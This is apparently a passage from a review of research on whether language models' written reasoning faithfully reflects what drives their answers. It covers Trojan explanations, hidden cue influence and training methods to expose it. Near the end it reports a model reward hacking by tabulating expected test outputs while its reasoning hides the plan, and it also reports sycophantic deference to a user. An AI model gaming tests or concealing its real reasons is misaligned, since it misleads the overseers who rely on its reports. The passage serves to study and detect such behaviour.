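Across three models and four datasets, average accuracy was 74.88%, against 74.80% for the best competing method in each case. To test whether the model was bypassing its reasoning, Wang and colleagues kept the reasoning and swapped in a different question. With Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions, the swap changed 35.8% of answers before the method was applied and 0.2% afterwards. But the figure rose from 38.2% to 48.0% on StrategyQA, where the method has to leave visible the part of the question that the model must judge true or false.

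Even a complete block doesn't limit the answer to what the written reasoning says. As the model writes each word, it computes internal values that draw on the question, and it uses those values as well as the words when it answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these values still contain information from the question. A cue could therefore affect the answer through them without appearing in the written reasoning. Viteri and colleagues' design avoids this particular leak because the model processes the written reasoning from scratch, without the question.

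Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, restrict how the question can influence the answer, but only during training. In one of their methods, only the reasoning part of each text contributes directly to changes in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They trained a model on mathematics problems in this way, then added wrong hints, which it had not seen in training. The model was as accurate without hints as one trained ordinarily, and it followed wrong hints about as often. When it followed one, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time, more often than after ordinary training. The finished model still sees the question when it answers, so the method does not guarantee that its reasoning will show every influence on the answer.

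### Trojan explanations

Even when the final step receives only a short text, that text may not mean what a reader thinks it means. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, raised this objection against earlier systems that classify texts in two stages. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers called the highlights faithful because the predictor had no other input.

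But the selector has access to the whole text and can classify it itself. It might highlight words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. The predictor could then infer the label from the position of the highlights and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation because it carries the information in a form that its readers do not expect.

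To test whether highlights contained such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for one system and 54.2% for another. On news articles covering four topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, its accuracy ranged from 35.4% to 42.4% across three systems. A second test used only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. On IMDB, these predicted one system's decisions 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same measures taken from the full review. Usable signals were therefore present, and the two-stage design did nothing to stop the predictors from using them, though Jacovi and Goldberg note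 that these results do not prove the predictors did so.

An explanation can also mislead without any hidden code. In one of their invented examples, a film review mentions Iran and says the writer was "disappointed" by the film's length. The selector has learned to associate Iran with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It then highlights only "disappointed", and the predictor answers negative. The highlighted word is readable and determines the predictor's answer, but it hides the selector's reason for the classification. The same could happen in factored decomposition if the model chooses an answer first and then picks subquestions to support it.

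These systems were also less accurate, making 13% to 22% more errors on IMDB than comparable models that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model decides from the full text and then looks for a passage that leads it to the same decision. This preserves accuracy, but the passage is only evidence for the decision and is no longer presented as its cause.

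Viteri and colleagues recognise that their model could hide an answer in its reasoning, but give several reasons why it probably doesn't. Training penalises text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, which discourages a private code. The reasoning also has a length limit, between 50 and 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the question-answering datasets. And as training on GSM8K progressed, Llama's reasoning became more useful to other models too, including GPT-2, which is much weaker and could hardly decipher a sophisticated code.

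The transfer to GPT-2 is good evidence against a private code. It is much weaker evidence against the Iran problem, because any model can follow a plain argument for a conclusion that the writer reached on other grounds. A text that only states the answer would also transfer. Viteri and colleagues accept that their method makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer without making it a record of the model's internal computation. They still argue that on hard problems the model cannot work out the answer while reading the question, so it has to use the written steps.

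### Tasks that require written reasoning

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) formalize that last argument as theorems in *Ceiling of a Task*. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. A longer input lets it do more computation in parallel but doesn't increase the number of steps it can perform in sequence. Writing a token and reading it back adds another pass, so a chain of thought lets the model build later steps on earlier ones.

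He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach. Now suppose someone replaces a model's reasoning with dots and asks for the answer. Producing the answer takes only a fixed number of passes, which such a circuit can reproduce. Hence

accuracy without the reasoning ≤ ceiling of the task

This holds no matter how the model was trained. If the model with its reasoning scores above the ceiling, the excess must come from what it wrote.

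For some tasks, the ceiling on accuracy is no better than chance. In one such task, an object with 60 possible orientations goes through a long series of rotations, whose order matters, and the model must name the final orientation. (For transformers with realistic numerical precision, this ceiling depends on the standard assumption that two classes of circuit, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different.) Small transformers trained to write down each intermediate orientation solved every series of up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

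The theorem applies to sufficiently long inputs, and deeper networks can track more rotations without writing anything down. Models with two layers could track about 8 rotations in a single pass, those with four layers about 30 and those with eight about 110. The task was difficult for large language models when He and colleagues described it in words. On four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with its full reasoning and at most 3% of the time without it.

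The ceiling is unknown on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, but experiments can still show how much a particular model depends on its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems. These results count against the suggestion by Du and colleagues that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. When Qwen3-32B saw only the first half of its reasoning on the AIME problems, it answered 33% correctly, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. The final step seems mainly to read off an answer that the reasoning has already reached, so a truncation test probably measures mostly whether the answer appears before the cut.

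On a task with a low ceiling, then, a model cannot reliably choose the right answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. This rules out one kind of Trojan explanation, but He and colleagues stress that their theorems don't require the reasoning to be readable or faithful. The theorems also offer little protection against such explanations on questions like the one about The Shins, which need only two facts and a comparison.

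They also don't help when a cue makes a hard problem easy. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right three times out of four. Copying the guess doesn't require a series of steps, however long the calculation it replaces. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the wrong guesses too, and its reasoning seldom mentioned them.

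## Training models to give explanations that predict their behaviour

Training does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the model usually still sees the question when it answers and can answer without using its stated reasoning. But training needs no formal language and does not require hiding anything from the model. It is difficult to decide what to reward, and many researchers have chosen to reward explanations that help a reader predict what the model will do.

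### Making explanations and later answers agree

Suppose a model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, then says that penguins can't. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the opposite answer about penguins. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) built training data without such conflicts. Given a question and its explanation, GPT-4 wrote related questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. Claude 2 was told to answer them consistently with the explanation. The researchers then finetuned Llama 2 13B on these examples.

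Chen and colleagues measured consistency as precision, the share of later answers that match a reader's predictions. A language model acted as the reader. Precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Accuracy also rose slightly, possibly because stronger models had written the examples. When Llama 2 produced all the data for one dataset itself, consistency improved by 4.4% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

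The sparrow example also shows that consistency can improve in the wrong way, since the model has to say that penguins can fly to agree with the explanation. Chen and colleagues use that answer to illustrate their training data. In one of their results, the untrained model was asked about a fourth season of *The Flash* and explained that television shows typically end after three seasons, but none of its later answers fitted this claim. Training made the explanation more precise. In another, about the release order of two Marvel films, the explanation contained the same two dates before and after training, but the share of consistent later answers rose from 6% to 95% because the model's behaviour had changed to fit the explanation. Both changes help a user predict the model, but only the first gives a better description of how it already behaved. Chen and colleagues treat consistency and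 faithfulness as separate properties.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) want to generalise this kind of training. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They would also score groups of related responses, giving 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. This training could change a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour or change its behaviour to fit its descriptions, and they expect each kind of change to help the other.

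Pres and colleagues also discuss the objection that training for consistency only moves the difficulty to specifying which responses ought to agree. They reply that checking two responses for consistency is easier than producing consistent ones, which is plausible for facts but less so for a model's reasons. A model could also avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to be useful. An example from *Self-CTRL* (2026) shows why predictability is not enough. A model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb" could explain itself accurately, and users could predict it perfectly, but the rule would be a poor one. Pres and colleagues would therefore combine consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness. They leave open how much this would reduce capability, and argue that better explanations could justify some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses.

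### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning directly for helping a reader predict the model. Their method has five steps:

1. Researchers create pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question is the same without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by turning "most" into "least".
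2. The model answers both questions, writing out its reasoning.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right. If a cue changed the answer, the rewritten reasoning says so outright.
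5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. Let x, r and y be the original question, reasoning and answer, and let x′ and y′ be the changed question and the model's actual answer to it. If g is the simulator, the reasoning scores

F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing r, because it may bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 1 if the reasoning helped and −1 if it misled. Hase and Potts use the comparison to set a weight R for each example, and training minimises

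L = −R ln p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R ln(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

where p is the probability the model gives to a text, plus marks successful reasoning and minus marks unsuccessful reasoning. (The full formula also has a small constant for numerical stability.)

The largest gains were in detecting when cues changed answers. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts suspect that also rewarding correct answers would prevent this drop, but they did not test it.

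In one test question, a woman has eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this was morally acceptable. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, called the act minor and agreed, as if the opinion had not influenced it. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still gave in to the user. The method rewards the model for disclosing an influence, whether or not the influence is good.

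### Reporting reasons or mentioning cues

The doughnut answer has two possible interpretations. The model may have learned to report what decided its answer, or it may have learned to look for a cue and mention it. The low rate of false alarms shows that it did not just mention every cue. The skill also carried over to cues and datasets that Hase and Potts had kept out of training.

Other results suggest that what the model learned was narrow. Some cues argue against an option, such as a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, these changed answers nearly as often as cues in favour of an option (18% of the time against 22%). Hase and Potts combined detection and false alarms into one score:

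√(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

Training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against an option.

For general changes to a question, simulator accuracy improved by about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, it improved because the model's answers became easier to predict without the reasoning, not because the reasoning was better. Training on cues did not help with general changes, nor did training on general changes help with cues. A model that had learned to report its reasons should have done better on all of these tests. The results fit a model that had learned only to recognise when a cue in favour of an option has changed its answer.

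Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied transfer with much simpler explanations. They blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's classification, then trained the model to name that word. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the word is "hate". An explanation passes their test if blanking out the named word changes the classification. On social media posts, training raised the pass rate of a 13-billion-parameter model from 14.0% to 25.5%. This is close to the 30.4% pass rate of the explanations constructed for training, which is itself low because removing one word seldom changes the classification.

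A model trained to explain its classifications by naming words also got better at other kinds of explanation, such as editing the text to reverse the classification. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. Training on social media posts improved word-naming by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics, but other kinds of explanation transferred less reliably. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in classification accuracy, but in their figures the larger model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 81.4% to between 65.3% and 70.3%, depending on the kind of explanation. The models were also old, based on Llama 2.

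In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, because planted cues and single words are far from ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function, randomNum(max, min), and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had apparently misled the model, since it made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts when the researchers' software changed them to a and b.

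Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved, including on prompts from a different source and on planted cues, which were not part of the training. Training them to write full explanations was less successful. The larger model became better at attributing its answers to cues, but the smaller one did not. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

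Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model uses information about its own internal state that is unavailable to others. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each learned to predict the other model's behaviour as well as that model learned to predict its own. So accurate predictions do not require special access to the process that produced the answer, since an outsider can learn the same patterns by observing the model.

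### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

Another approach does not ask whether the reasoning predicts answers to changed questions, but whether other models can follow it. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, assume that reasoning others can follow is more likely to be faithful. In their method, REMUL, a model writes its reasoning and an answer a. Software cuts the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models see the question and the shortened reasoning, and continue each version to an answer of their own. The reward is

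r = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

where aᵢⱼ is listener i's answer from cut j, and each match counts as 1. The maximum is therefore 9.

A wrong answer that all the listeners share receives the same reward as a right one. Training on this reward alone lowered average accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 points for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Adding a reward for correct answers did not work well, because the two rewards interfered with each other. Sivakumaran and colleagues instead trained for correctness separately, adjusting the model only on the words of the final answer. This left the two models 1.8 and 1.5 points above their original accuracy, respectively.

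The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over the four benchmarks. The last two columns come from the truncation and corruption tests, and higher scores mean the answer depends more on the reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Cue mentioned | Truncation score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Matching answers only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
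| REMUL (matching, then correct answers) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Cue mentions only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

REMUL beats the untrained model in every column. But a developer would probably train for correct answers anyway, and REMUL is less accurate than that training by 1.0 point on Qwen3-14B and about 1.6 points on Phi-4, so some of the loss in accuracy remains.

In the last row, training rewarded only mentions of cues. The model mentioned cues most often, but its accuracy fell by about 5 points and its answers depended less on its reasoning than before. More frequent mentions are therefore not enough to show that a model has become more faithful overall. Counterfactual Simulation Training also penalises false reports of influence, so it may not have the same effect.

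The listeners also provide only indirect evidence of faithfulness. As with Markovian training, other models may be able to follow the reasoning even if it does not describe how the first model reached its answer.

### When faithfulness tests disagree

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether improvement on one faithfulness test carries over to others. Its framework, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought for a question and scores them on one test. It then trains the model on the highest-scoring chain, and in some runs also trains it to avoid the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then run all the other tests on the trained model.

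The experiments used four tests that alter the model's reasoning: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler and paraphrasing it. With three small models and two training methods, this gave 72 cases per dataset in which a model was trained on one test and scored on another. The score on the other test improved in 45 cases on OpenBookQA (science questions) and 51 on LogiQA (logic questions). If training on one test had no systematic effect on the others, about 36 would improve by chance. The tests therefore have something in common, but a better score on one often comes with no improvement, or a decline, on another.

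The clearest conflict was between inserting mistakes, which should change the model's answer, and paraphrasing, which should not. Training models to respond to mistakes worsened their paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it made them more sensitive to any change in wording.

Sun and colleagues got more consistent transfer from a test that alters the model instead of the text. The test makes the model unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes. Training for a high score on this test improved scores on the text-based tests in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Accuracy rose on OpenBookQA and barely changed on average on LogiQA, so better scores need not reduce accuracy. But Sun and colleagues stress that they measured whether the tests agree with each other, not whether any of them is valid.

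Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a cue had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue's influence in 89.4% of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. They also measured how far the probabilities of the answers shifted when the model could no longer attend to its reasoning. A larger shift should mean greater reliance on the reasoning, but Qwen3-8B had the smaller shift even though it acknowledged the cue more often. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is unreliable. Another possibility is that a model can disclose a cue without relying on its written reasoning, or the reverse.

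Zaman and Srivastava offer evidence for that second reading. They asked whether reasoning that never mentions a cue can still carry the cue's effect to the answer. Let x be a question without the cue, c the reasoning the model writes for it, and c* the reasoning it writes when the cue is present. They gave the model the plain question with each piece of reasoning and compared the probability p of the answer that the cue favours:

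indirect effect = average of p(x, c*) − p(x, c)

Neither term includes the cue in the question, so any difference must come through the reasoning. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this effect was statistically significant in all three small models and on all three datasets, even though c* did not mention the professor. The reasoning was therefore more than a justification added afterwards. In some cases the cue also had a large direct effect that did not pass through the reasoning.

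This supports their claim that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, though readers still could not tell from the reasoning that the answer would have been different without the professor. Zaman and Srivastava accept that it is useful to measure whether models mention a known cue, but they warn about training models to mention artificial cues. They recommend more general objectives that encourage models to reveal the real influences on their answers.

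Jia and colleagues' method, in which only the reasoning directly changes the weights, is closer to that recommendation because it does not reward mentioning a cue. Besides mathematics, they tried it on repairing faulty programs. The reward depended only on tests the model could see, so the model could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Under ordinary training it often did this, and its reasoning almost never revealed the plan. With their method, the reasoning revealed the plan much more often, but the model still cheated, and its programs passed only about 32% of the hidden tests.
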